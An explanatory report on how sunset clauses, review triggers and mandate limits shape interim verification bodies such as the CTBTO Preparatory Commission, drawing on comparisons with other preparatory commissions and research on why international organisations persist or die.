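# Sunset Clauses, Review Triggers and Mandate Limits for Interim Verification Bodies

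## What interim verification bodies are and how they go wrong

An interim verification body is a temporary organisation that prepares or carries out checks on compliance with an international agreement before, or in place of, a permanent body. Governments have used such bodies to prepare for a ban on nuclear tests, to search Iraq for forbidden weapons and to find out who used chemical weapons in Syria. Each works under a mandate, the text that sets out what it may do, for whom and for how long.

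Some interim bodies have lasted for decades, some have taken on work they were not originally given, and some have closed while they still had work to do. Drafters try to prevent these problems with a few devices. A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a stated date or event unless someone acts to extend it. A renewal vote is a decision members must take to extend a body beyond its current term. A review trigger is a date, event or measured threshold that obliges members to re-examine the body. Mandates may also limit a body's tasks and include a hand-over clause, which settles where its staff, data, equipment and duties go when it ends.

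### Verification and the wait for entry into force

A panel of government experts, in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), described verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. Those obligations may come from a treaty or from a decision of the UN Security Council, so a state can face verification without having signed a treaty. The panel acknowledged that where goods have both civil and military uses, inspectors may miss a violation, or find the activity and be unable to confirm that it is illicit.

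Some fields still have no agreed definition of verification. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) noted that nuclear disarmament has none and set out a working definition for its own use, describing verification as a process driven by the parties to a specific agreement, using technologies and procedures they have agreed on. This makes it awkward to prepare verification early, because the details depend on an agreement that may not yet bind anybody.

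Most large treaties do not bind a state when its representative signs. Signature expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A state consents to be bound later, by ratifying. The time between signature and ratification lets a government seek approval at home and pass the laws it needs. The treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number or list of states has ratified it.

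Before a treaty enters into force, signatories' one duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, until they make clear that they do not intend to join. A United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties cites Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for this rule. States that have already ratified have the same duty, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", so a very long wait puts the duty in doubt.

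The wait also creates a practical problem, because a verification system has to work on the day the treaty takes effect and can take many years to build. The CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* recounts that the states that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 needed 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, many of them in remote places, so they created an interim organisation. Such a body may also run the verification system before the treaty is in force, which is called provisional operation. This gives the staff practice and lets hesitant governments see what the system can detect.

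### The main kinds of interim body

A preparatory commission is a body that a treaty's signatories set up to prepare for its permanent organisation. Its members share the cost, and they can include states that have not ratified the treaty and may never do so. If all goes to plan, the commission dissolves when the permanent organisation opens.

The Security Council can create inspection bodies without waiting for ratification, because its decisions can bind a country that never agreed to inspection. In 1999 it set up the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Such a body is interim because it responds to a particular emergency, and the Council can end it.

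Expert panels are smaller. Some report to the Security Council on whether states respect sanctions, as a group of experts did in 2006 on the arms embargo in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Others study verification methods and do not carry out inspections. One such panel, with experts from 25 countries, wrote the 2023 report on nuclear disarmament. It met in Geneva for four one-week sessions and finished when it had adopted the text.

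No international body yet verifies an agreement on artificial intelligence. Researchers and policymakers have proposed several.

### Three failures

A body is in limbo when it continues although the event meant to complete or end its work has not happened. The test-ban commission dates from November 1996, and nine of the 44 required states have still not ratified the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, lists the commission's duration as "Indefinite" in *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. A body in limbo may be busy and competent, but its members keep paying for preparations that have no foreseeable end, and nothing obliges them to ask whether the arrangement still makes sense.

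Such bodies persist for good reasons. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, collects the main ones from the theoretical literature. An institution is easier to maintain than to build. Its members acquire expertise specific to it and adapt their own arrangements because they expect it to last. Its staff have careers to protect. Verification bodies seem especially prone to persisting, since much of their cost lies in equipment and training that members have already paid for and could not recover by closing the body.

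Mandate expansion is the growth of a body's tasks beyond those it was created for, with or without a formal decision. The test-ban commission, for instance, has agreed to supply data from its stations to national tsunami warning centres, as the CTBTO reports. Such additions often have merit when members consider them one at a time, which is partly why expansion is hard to police. Organisational theorists, in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's summary, expect staff who have finished their central task to look for new ones. New tasks also bring new beneficiaries who would lose something if the body closed, so expansion can prolong limbo.

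Some bodies have the opposite problem and close while their work is still needed. In October 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have continued the UN inquiry into chemical weapons attacks in Syria, and the inquiry closed the next month, before the attacks of 2018. When a body closes early, its staff disperse and its informants may lose touch. A hand-over clause can save the archive and equipment, but somebody still has to carry on the investigation.

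Precautions against limbo and mandate expansion can cause this kind of closure. A drafter who fears limbo will set an end date, which may arrive before the work is complete. The date also gives a state under investigation, or its allies, a known moment to bargain or block. A drafter worried about mandate expansion will write a short list of permitted tasks. The body may then have no authority to act when a violation takes an unforeseen form, and its members may conclude that it is no longer useful.

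In a joint submission published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR, 2026), human rights groups also opposed standardised sunset provisions for human rights mandates and argued that any review should give priority to the views of victims, survivors and their families. Arms inspection has no exactly equivalent group, but the objection to standardised provisions still applies, because a uniform clause takes no account of whether the violations have stopped.

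### The default outcome

Whether a precaution leads to closure depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens to the body if its members decide nothing. Without a sunset clause, the body continues, and those who want it closed must win a decision. A sunset clause makes the body end by default, which shifts that burden to those who want to keep it.

Suppose a commission of 100 member states decides everything by consensus, and 99 of them want it to continue. If its mandate is open-ended, the remaining state cannot close it. If the mandate lapses after three years unless the members extend it, that state can end the commission by withholding its agreement, even though no member's view of the work has changed. However, an open-ended mandate also lets a single state preserve a commission that the other 99 want to close.

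Under majority voting the default matters less, because a determined majority can get the result it wants whatever the default is. The default still decides the result when votes are tied, when members disagree about what should replace the body, or when they are not paying attention. Inattention is common. More than 85 per cent of UN mandates contain no provision for review or termination, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025), and a United Nations (2025) working group heard that mandates often renew themselves "through inertia rather than deliberate decision". The officials who run a programme cannot correct this on their own. The United Nations' 2025 report on its mandate review describes mandates as "the property and responsibility of Member States", which alone may create, review or retire them.

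A sunset clause changes the default from continuation to closure, so the body ends unless members vote to renew it. A review trigger by itself only requires members to examine the body, which can survive a damning review if they make no decision afterwards. Limits on tasks set a default for activities the mandate does not mention, either letting the body proceed until members object or making it wait for their approval. Budgets complicate these defaults because a body with an open-ended mandate usually needs new funding every year or two, and members who cannot agree to close it may be able to withhold that funding.

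### How often international organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Many scholars have assumed that international organisations almost never do. Her dataset includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She sorted the defunct organisations by how they ended.

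| Way of ending | Meaning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | A successor with a different membership, mandate or function takes over | 61 |
| Dissolution | Members agree to end the organisation, or all but two withdraw | 58 |
| Desuetude | The organisation shows no activity for more than ten years | 48 |
| Merger or absorption | It joins, or disappears into, another organisation | 40 |
| Expiry | Its founding treaty runs out and members do not extend it | 4 |

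The cause is unknown in the few remaining cases. Successions, dissolutions and mergers total 159, so nearly three-quarters of the deaths required some agreement among members. Only four organisations expired, among them the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002. This low number does not mean that sunset clauses seldom work, because most founding treaties have no end date and the table does not show how many organisations that had one obtained an extension.

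The organisations that ended had an average age of 23 years, and 47 of them ended within a decade of their founding. This average excludes surviving organisations, so it is not a life expectancy. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated how the risk of ending varies by type, using a proportional hazards model, which separates the effect of each feature on the risk over time. In the version that counts successions and mergers as survival, security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk of economic organisations (coefficient 0.581), while technical and scientific organisations had about 0.47 times the risk of economic organisations (coefficient −0.754). An interim verification body does technical work for a security purpose, so one result suggests a higher risk for it and the other a lower risk.

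A more serious obstacle to applying these figures is that the dataset leaves out bodies that were meant to be temporary, such as the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and bodies created by existing organisations. The second exclusion covers Security Council inspectors and sanctions panels, and by the same reasoning would cover preparatory commissions. Earlier work by Shanks and colleagues, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites, found that between 1981 and 1992 offshoots of existing organisations died at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states. Her later article, *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), finds that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause of death and that new organisations are among the most vulnerable. Interim bodies are new by design, so their mortality may well be higher than 39 per cent, but neither of her studies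 measures it.

A count of deaths also misses organisations that stay open but achieve little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Julia Gray (2018) classified 70 international economic organisations for each year from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or listed it as inactive. She measured the output of active organisations by their members' trade, which she compared with the predictions of a gravity model. This standard model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She classified an active organisation as alive if its members traded at least as much as the model predicted, and as a "zombie" if they traded less.

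Across all the years, about 52 per cent came out as alive, 38 per cent as zombies and 10 per cent as dead. An organisation can move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union went from zombie in 1994 to alive in 2013, after its members began meeting again. Gray acknowledges that the measure is blunt because it does not count success in another field. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

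Limbo and zombie status are different. A commission that builds monitoring stations every year while its treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs is in limbo, but it is not a zombie. A sanctions panel might be a zombie if it meets on schedule and learns nothing, even though no event is overdue. Gray's explanation of why some organisations are alive and others are not may still matter for interim bodies. She found that organisations were more often alive when their secretariats had real authority and were in cities where people wanted to work. She takes a desirable location as a sign that a secretariat can attract good staff. Short mandates could plausibly hurt recruitment too, though she did not test that.

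Inactivity is not always a reason to close an organisation. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, replaces her three categories with four (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and warns against premature termination. A dormant organisation can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at low cost until political conditions change. Her example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. Its members kept meeting in the late 1950s with much less to do, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which took up economic policy, data collection and country reviews. Gray also distinguishes organisations that lack administrative capacity from those whose member states will not authorise meaningful action, and argues that redesign cannot solve the second problem. A preparatory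 commission whose treaty is still waiting for ratifications usually has that second problem. Better drafting can change what its members must decide and when, but it cannot make states ratify.

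## A body that ends when the treaty takes effect

Preparatory commissions seldom have an end date. They usually last until the parties to the treaty have held their first meeting, where the permanent organisation takes over. This is sensible because nobody can know in advance when enough governments will ratify, and a commission that closed too early would leave the new organisation with nothing to start from. The arrangement works well if the first meeting takes place, but it makes no provision for what happens if the meeting is never held.

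### Paragraph 21 and the 44 states

The test-ban treaty's signatories created their commission on 19 November 1996. Under paragraph 21 of CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the commission lasts until the Conference of the States Parties has finished its first session. That conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

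Under these two rules, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of the 44 states ratifies, the parties then hold their first session, and the Commission ends when that session closes. These steps follow more or less automatically once all 44 states have ratified, but any one of those states can delay the whole sequence by not ratifying.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which moved the treaty further from taking effect and the Preparatory Commission further from ending. The Commission turned 30 in November 2026.

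The resolution sets no date for reconsidering the Commission, provides for no vote on extending it, and does not say what happens if the first session never takes place. If consensus fails, members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a single objector cannot stop the Commission's ordinary work. The signatories who adopted the resolution could presumably adopt another to close the Commission, but nothing obliges them to discuss it.

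The wait is expensive because paragraph 13 requires the Commission to have the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force. Stations take longer to build than the 180 days that follow the last ratification, so the Commission has to start building before then. It also has to keep the network running and close to readiness, because nobody can predict when the treaty will take effect. A commission that only drafted rules would avoid this expense, because it could stop meeting once its drafts were finished.

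Delegates had reason from the start to expect trouble with entry into force. States negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the negotiations ended there in August 1996 without unanimity, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote the next month. The vote overcame the objections to adoption, but the text still let any of the 44 listed states prevent entry into force, and India had already made clear that it would not sign.

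Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reported that the Commission's opening session lasted three days and broke up without agreement on a budget, a structure or senior staff. The immediate dispute was over which countries would get the senior posts. Russia refused to approve the budget or the head of the secretariat until members settled this, and Iran vetoed the final compromise. Several delegates also asked why the Commission needed to hurry, which Johnson connected with a widespread belief that the treaty was unlikely to enter into force soon. Some delegations saw the delay as a chance to save money. The session resumed in March 1997, and the secretariat started work in Vienna that month.

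### What the Commission has built

Despite that start, the Commission has built most of its network. At the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations were certified, according to CTBTO. A certified station has met all the technical specifications and counts as an operational part of the system. The other 28 were at very different stages.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Stations |
|---|---|
| Certified | 293 |
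| Installed but not certified | 8 |
| Under construction | 2 |
| Contract under negotiation | 5 |
| Not started | 13 |

Station installation has slowed a great deal. The Washington Times (2007) reported that 240 stations existed in May 2007. By the end of 2025, 301 had been installed, an increase of about 60 in more than 18 years, and the Commission certified only one station that year. Some slowing was inevitable because the easier sites came first, and some of the missing stations depend more on political agreement than on engineering. Even so, work has not begun on 13 stations, although the Commission's task is to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect.

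The stations detect vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect radioactive particles. Some also measure radioactive noble gases, which can leak from an underground explosion and help show that it was nuclear. The Commission plans 40 noble gas systems, of which it had installed 32 and certified 26. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were certified to analyse particles, but only five to analyse noble gases.

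The legal arrangements are also incomplete. The network's sites are in 89 countries, and the Commission negotiates an agreement with each host on matters such as maintenance, tax exemption and customs. Fifty hosts have signed one, and 42 of the agreements are in force. Elsewhere the Commission must rely on less formal cooperation, which can delay replacement parts at customs.

Aging equipment is now a bigger problem for the CTBTO than building stations. The organization acknowledges that it has put off replacing major equipment by extending its life, and that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. In 2023 the secretariat proposed a two-stage plan for maintaining the network. The first stage covered 2024 and 2025, and members were still considering options and costs for the second during 2025. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The 1996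 resolution provided money for the Commission to build stations and run them provisionally, but its drafters can hardly have expected the Commission to replace a generation of equipment before the treaty took effect.

The Commission operates as a substantial international organisation but lacks the legal basis of one. It had 187 signatories at the end of 2025 and 325 staff on fixed-term appointments, about two-thirds of them in verification work.

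### The yearly budget as an informal check

Members never vote on whether the Commission should exist, but its annual bill gives every government a regular occasion to ask whether the work is worth the money. The Commission bills members under a scale based on the one the United Nations uses. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving its bill loses its vote until it pays, unless the Commission accepts that the failure was beyond the state's control.

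The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when its unpaid dues had reached $38 million. Its share was nearly a quarter of the body's budget of about $100 million, and the Bush administration opposed the treaty. From 2002 the administration withheld about $800,000 a year intended for on-site inspections, which it thought would be ineffective. Larger shortfalls followed when the State Department requested only $14 million for 2006, against annual dues of about $23 million, and then missed an internal deadline for raising its next request.

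According to The Washington Times, most of the political appointees who dealt with the issue were untroubled, because the United States would keep receiving data from the stations regardless of its debt. Intelligence officials and some civil servants worried more, because the Commission could put monitoring stations in China and Iran, where the United States had no access of its own. One official added that the organisation could not employ Americans until the arrears were paid. The officials in Vienna feared that other countries would copy the American example and warned that they could not complete the network without the money.

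The funding shortfall was a poor substitute for a review. Part of it reflected a considered objection to one activity, but much of it came from general budget cuts and a missed deadline. No other member had to say whether it agreed with the objection. Losing its vote also put little pressure on a government that cared mainly about the data. One state paid nearly a quarter of the budget, so its decisions counted for far more than those of the small contributors, who could have withheld everything without much effect.

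Money is tight again. In late 2025 the members froze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it buys. The 2026 budget is equivalent to $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, at the Commission's accounting rate of one euro to one dollar. Collection of contributions has also worsened. By the end of 2025 members had paid 84.3 per cent of that year's contributions in dollars and 83.5 per cent of those in euros, compared with 95.4 and 93.4 per cent a year earlier. Only 104 states had paid in full.

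The CTBTO publishes these rates as totals, without naming debtors. A fall of about ten percentage points in one year is hard to explain by small contributors alone. But if the American share is still close to a quarter, the United States must have paid at least part of its 2025 bill, because the whole shortfall was only about a sixth of the total.

Members have covered some of the gap with one-time money from the Commission's $26.1 million cash surplus for 2022 and 2023. Signatories gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, most of which went to maintaining the stations. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the zero-growth budget and urged states to settle their arrears, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). A statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, also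 backed a request for the secretariat to identify what it would have to change in its strategy for 2026 to 2029.

Such a discussion may set priorities, but it starts from the amount of money available and does not address how long members want to go on preparing. A tight budget can leave a commission with a worse network and its future still undecided.

### Commissions whose end event came or is due

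Four other preparatory commissions had almost the same lifetime clause. Two closed after roughly four years, the law of the sea commission lasted about 12, and the newest is due to close in January 2027. In the table, each commission's life runs from its first meeting to the first meeting of the treaty's parties.

| Subject of the treaty | Ratifications required | Commission first met | Parties first met | Approximate life |
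|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea, including the seabed authority | Any 60 states | 1983 | Mid-1990s | 12 years |
| Chemical weapons | Any 65 states | February 1993 | May 1997 | 4 years |
| International Criminal Court | Any 60 states | February 1999 | September 2002 | 3½ years |
| High-seas biodiversity | Any 60 states | June 2024 | Due January 2027 | 2½ years |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | November 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |

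The chemical weapons commission is the closest comparison, because it also had to prepare an inspectorate. OPCW's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993) records that signatories created it in Paris on 13 January 1993 and that it first met in The Hague the next month. The convention entered into force in April 1997. OPCW's *Preparatory Commission* lists a decision of 14 May 1997 on transferring the commission's property and functions to the new organisation. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, did not ratify until that November. If the convention had required every state with such weapons to ratify, its commission would have had to wait too.

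The newest commission, which is preparing for an agreement on conserving marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement), is now close to its end. It will cease to exist when the first conference of the parties concludes, according to the third paragraph of the draft that became resolution 78/272 (UN General Assembly, *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 2024), which the Assembly adopted on 24 April 2024. The agreement received its 60th ratification on 19 September 2025 and entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental talks.

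The agreement also requires the UN Secretary-General to convene the first conference within a year of entry into force, and the United Nations has scheduled it for 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York. Once 60 states had ratified, everyone could therefore work out roughly when the commission would close.

Its members had argued at the outset over how long the commission should last. Russia proposed two amendments, which it presented as giving all UN members equal decision-making rights and removing political language. Singapore, which had drafted the resolution, objected that they would end the commission's work prematurely. The Caribbean states also opposed them and said that restricting the work to less than a year would not be prudent (UN General Assembly, *73rd plenary meeting*, 2024). Only five states voted for the first amendment. Four countries had ratified the agreement by then. The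 commission did not open its first full session until 14 April 2025, so a one-year limit would have closed it ten days later.

Even when the end event comes promptly, a body's work may be unfinished. The commission held its last scheduled session in March and April 2026. Delegates settled the arrangements for a data-sharing platform and a special fund, but could not agree on the conference's rules of procedure, the terms of reference for its subsidiary bodies or the financial rules. They forwarded those texts with the disputed passages in brackets. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026), the co-chairs warned that there was no reason to expect such differences to be easier to resolve at the conference.

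Those disputes could have lasting consequences. The Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) argues that early decisions that look procedural often fix how an institution works for years. Still, an unfinished inspectorate would be more serious, because the high-seas commission has no monitoring network to hand over and the parties can keep negotiating rules among themselves.

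### How much the ratification rule explains

The five commissions had much the same sunset clause, so the clause cannot explain why their lifetimes differed so much. The treaties' entry-into-force rules are the more likely explanation. Four of the treaties needed a certain number of ratifications, which could come from any states. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until every state on a specific list has ratified it, however many others do.

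According to the ratification dates in the annual report, more than 65 states had ratified the test-ban treaty by the end of 2001. If the treaty had required only that any 65 states ratify it, followed by a 180-day wait, it would have been in force by roughly the middle of 2002. The Commission would then have closed after about five and a half years, with paragraph 21 unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the same governments would have ratified on the same dates, which is doubtful. Some may have been willing to ratify because the treaty would not bind them until their rivals had joined. Others might have ratified sooner if doing so could have brought the treaty into force. Negotiators may also choose a strict rule when they already expect resistance, in which case the disagreement that causes the delay also partly explains the rule. Only one of the five is a named-list treaty, so the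 comparison cannot separate these explanations.

A numerical threshold for ratification does not guarantee that a commission will be short-lived. The law of the sea commission lasted about three times as long as the International Criminal Court's, although both treaties needed 60 ratifications from any states. Industrialised countries objected to the law of the sea treaty's rules on deep-seabed mining, and most of them stayed out. The treaty did not receive its 60th ratification until November 1993, and it entered into force a year later. Still, a numerical threshold allows a large enough group of willing states to end the wait eventually.

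Under the easier rule, a test-ban organisation that opened in 2002 would not have included China, India or the United States. Its costs would have fallen on the states that had ratified, so it would also have lost its largest contributor, the United States. The signatories of 1996 effectively chose between a treaty that might bind too few of the important states and one that might never bind any. Their choice also determined how long the Commission would last, although most of them probably did not have that in mind.

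### The case for having stayed open

Supporters of the Commission can fairly reply that limbo has preserved a working monitoring network. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, seismic signals could show that there had been an explosion, but evidence that it was nuclear came from traces of radioactive material. The Commission said its station near Yellowknife in northern Canada had detected them. The Washington Times attributed this account to Daryl Kimball, who headed the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty.

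If the signatories had given the Commission a ten-year life in November 1996, it would have expired the month after that test. Governments might well have agreed to extend it, but they would have had to bargain over the extension while the Commission's largest contributor opposed the treaty and was behind with its payments.

Many governments regard the network as a success in its own right. At a meeting described in Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Germany called it "the smoke detector" that keeps the world safe, and argued that it benefits non-signatories as well as signatories. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, says the treaty itself still functions because all the signatories comply with it. These are supporters' judgements, and compliance has causes other than the network. The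 North Korean detection is stronger evidence because it is something the stations actually did.

The Commission is not as good as a treaty in force, because on-site inspections can begin only at entry into force. Until then, it trains inspectors and tests equipment but cannot send a team to a suspicious site under the treaty. In 2025 it confirmed that Namibia would host its next full inspection exercise, the first since 2014. The detection record does not show whether the Commission needed a mandate with no review. Members could have kept the stations running and still required themselves to decide, every ten years or so, how to pay for replacing them.

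Germany's praise unintentionally points to another difficulty. The commission shares its results with every signatory, so states have one less reason to ratify, and the commission has little more to offer a government that is content not to. The American officials who shrugged off the loss of their vote in 2007 reasoned in much the same way about paying. Access to the data is unlikely to explain the nine missing ratifications, since those officials' main objections were that the United States might need to test again and that other countries could cheat undetected.

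## Fixed end dates and limits on extension

A fixed end date protects members against an indefinite interim period better than an end event does, because the date arrives whatever governments do. By contrast, nine states can keep the test-ban commission open by not ratifying the treaty. But with a fixed date, drafters have to guess years ahead how long the politics will take.

Drafters use dates in three main ways. A hard date ends an arrangement unless members amend the founding text or agree a new one. A capped extension lets an organ of the body postpone the end, but only up to a final limit set in the text. A proposal date requires somebody to put forward a replacement by a certain day, but the interim arrangement continues even if members do nothing.

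### Provisional members of the seabed authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It took over from a preparatory commission in November 1994, when most industrialised countries had not yet ratified the law of the sea convention. To bring them in, governments had just revised the convention's mining rules in a supplementary agreement, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). States that supported the revision could apply it provisionally from 16 November 1994 and take part in the authority while their parliaments considered ratification.

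The agreement took full effect on 28 July 1996. From then on, a state that had not ratified it could remain a provisional member until 16 November 1996. The authority's Council could extend this by up to two years in total, at the state's request, if it was satisfied that the state was trying in good faith to join. The latest possible end date was therefore 16 November 1998. Provisional members had the same rights as full members and had to contribute to the budget.

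A separate clause covered the possibility that the agreement would never take effect. Provisional application would end on 16 November 1998 unless at least seven states from a list of early investors in seabed mining, five of them developed countries, had consented to be bound. Enough of them consented before the deadline.

Two weeks after the agreement took effect, the acting president of the International Seabed Authority's Council pointed out that provisional membership would end unless the Council extended it (*Statement by the Acting President of the Council Concerning Provisional Membership*, 1996). Governments then had to apply for an extension. In letters that the Authority circulated, Belarus asked for the full two years, and Belgium asked to stay until 16 November 1998 "at the latest" and reported that it had started ratifying.

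The Council was flexible about the earlier deadlines. On 16 March 1998, it extended the membership of Canada and Ukraine for one year, backdated four months to 16 November 1997 (International Seabed Authority, 1998). It could not be flexible about the final date, because the agreement set that limit and the Council had no power to change it.

Some members nevertheless seem to have expected the remaining states to ratify in time. The United Nations' *Seabed Assembly Elects Members to Council of Authority* (1998) reports that in March 1998 the authority's Assembly elected the United States and Canada to the Council for four years from January 1999. Both were still provisional members, and that status was due to end about six weeks before the new term began. That August, a report by the International Seabed Authority (1998) listed them among 11 provisional members.

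The United States did not ratify. Its provisional membership ended on 16 November 1998 because the Senate had not given its consent, and it became an observer (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Of the 11, only the United States and the United Arab Emirates are now on the International Seabed Authority's list of observer states.

The deadline stopped the United States from enjoying a member's rights indefinitely without ratifying. But it failed to persuade the Senate, and the authority lost the participation of an important state. The authority survived because the deadline applied to individual memberships, whereas a similar deadline in its own mandate would have closed it.

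### INTELSAT and the deadline for a replacement

INTELSAT was an international consortium that owned and operated communications satellites. Governments set it up in August 1964, before they knew what a global satellite system would cost or who would use it most. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives members ownership of the satellites and votes on the governing committee in proportion to their investment. An American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, managed the system. European and Commonwealth countries had an obvious interest in reducing the American role later.

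Article IX set out a timetable for replacing these terms. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The report had to represent all shades of opinion and consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent or create an organisation with its own international staff. The United States then had to convene a conference.

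| Step | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reports on permanent arrangements | 1 January 1969 | Report ready for the 1969 conference |
| Governments meet to consider the report | Within three months of the report | Conference opened in February 1969 |
| Permanent agreement takes effect | 1 January 1970 (a target) | 1973 |

The reporting deadline seems to have prompted governments to start work early. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* includes an American paper on the permanent arrangements from October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. INTELSAT's *List of Documents* (1969) includes the committee's report among the papers for the Washington conference of February and March 1969. The permanent agreement did not open for signature until 20 August 1971 (INTELSAT, 1971), and it took effect about three years after the target.

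The wording of Article IX partly explains why the earlier steps happened on time and the last one did not. It firmly required the committee to report, but governments had only to "seek to ensure" that the permanent arrangements came quickly, with 1970 as the aim. The committee could finish its report by a set date, but the permanent arrangements had to wait until dozens of governments settled a dispute about ownership and approved the result at home.

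The satellite service continued after the target was missed because, under Article XV, the interim agreement remained in effect until the permanent one replaced it. INTELSAT therefore had a deadline for proposals but no end date, and if the talks had failed, it could have remained interim indefinitely, like the test-ban commission. It avoided this partly because its members had to start negotiating while the interim arrangements were still fairly new.

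### The interim procedure for hazardous chemicals

The Rotterdam Convention governs trade in certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides. It requires prior informed consent: a government receives information about a chemical's risks and then decides whether to allow imports. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), were already running a voluntary version when governments at the 1992 Rio summit called for a binding agreement by 2000. Governments adopted the Convention on 10 September 1998, but it did not take effect until 24 February 2004, according to the introduction to the Rotterdam Convention (2019).

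For those five and a half years, governments used a voluntary interim procedure. According to a note by the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat, the conference that adopted the convention changed the existing voluntary scheme to closely resemble the new rules, and asked the heads of FAO and UNEP to provide its secretariat. Governments could therefore use almost the same system before and after the convention took effect.

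The interim procedure ran alongside the binding one for two years after the Rotterdam Convention took effect, and ended in February 2006. This gave governments that had taken part voluntarily but had not ratified some time to do so before they lost access. The convention's *Transitional arrangements* lists the decision on the changeover, which the parties made at their first conference.

This kind of date gives only partial protection against indefinite delay. The two years began when the convention took effect, so if too few states had ratified it, the period would never have begun. It limited only how long the old procedure could continue after its replacement arrived.

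Governments planned the end of the procedure well in advance. The committee preparing for the Rotterdam Convention discussed how to discontinue it in late 2000, more than three years before the convention took effect, and asked for a further paper setting out options. The secretariat produced one for the next session and another paper on the subject for the session after that. Working out beforehand what needs to move makes a two-year overlap easier to use well.

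### Why states limit how long they are bound

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has developed the main theory of why governments put end dates in international agreements. She argues that governments often cannot tell in advance who will gain most from an agreement, which may make a permanent commitment too risky to accept.

Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) sets out a formal model in which states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains, and can then renegotiate it. The more uncertain the division is at the start, the more useful a limited term becomes.

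Suppose two states are considering a 20-year agreement that would produce 20 units of benefit a year. Each expects to receive 10, but market changes may leave one of them with only 4, and neither knows which. Either could earn 6 a year without the agreement. The unlucky state would receive 80 units over 20 years, compared with 120 if it had stayed out, so a cautious government might refuse to join. Now suppose the agreement lasts five years and the states then renegotiate to restore an even split. The unlucky state would receive 20 units in the first five years and 150 in the next 15, for a total of 170. It would be better off joining as long as it loses less than 50 units to renegotiation.

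The example also shows why a short term is not always best. Governments have to pay for each renegotiation. If benefits rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise, governments may learn little about its effects from five years of results, and she finds that limited duration is less valuable. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos adds that governments should use end dates more when they are averse to risk and less when renegotiation is expensive.

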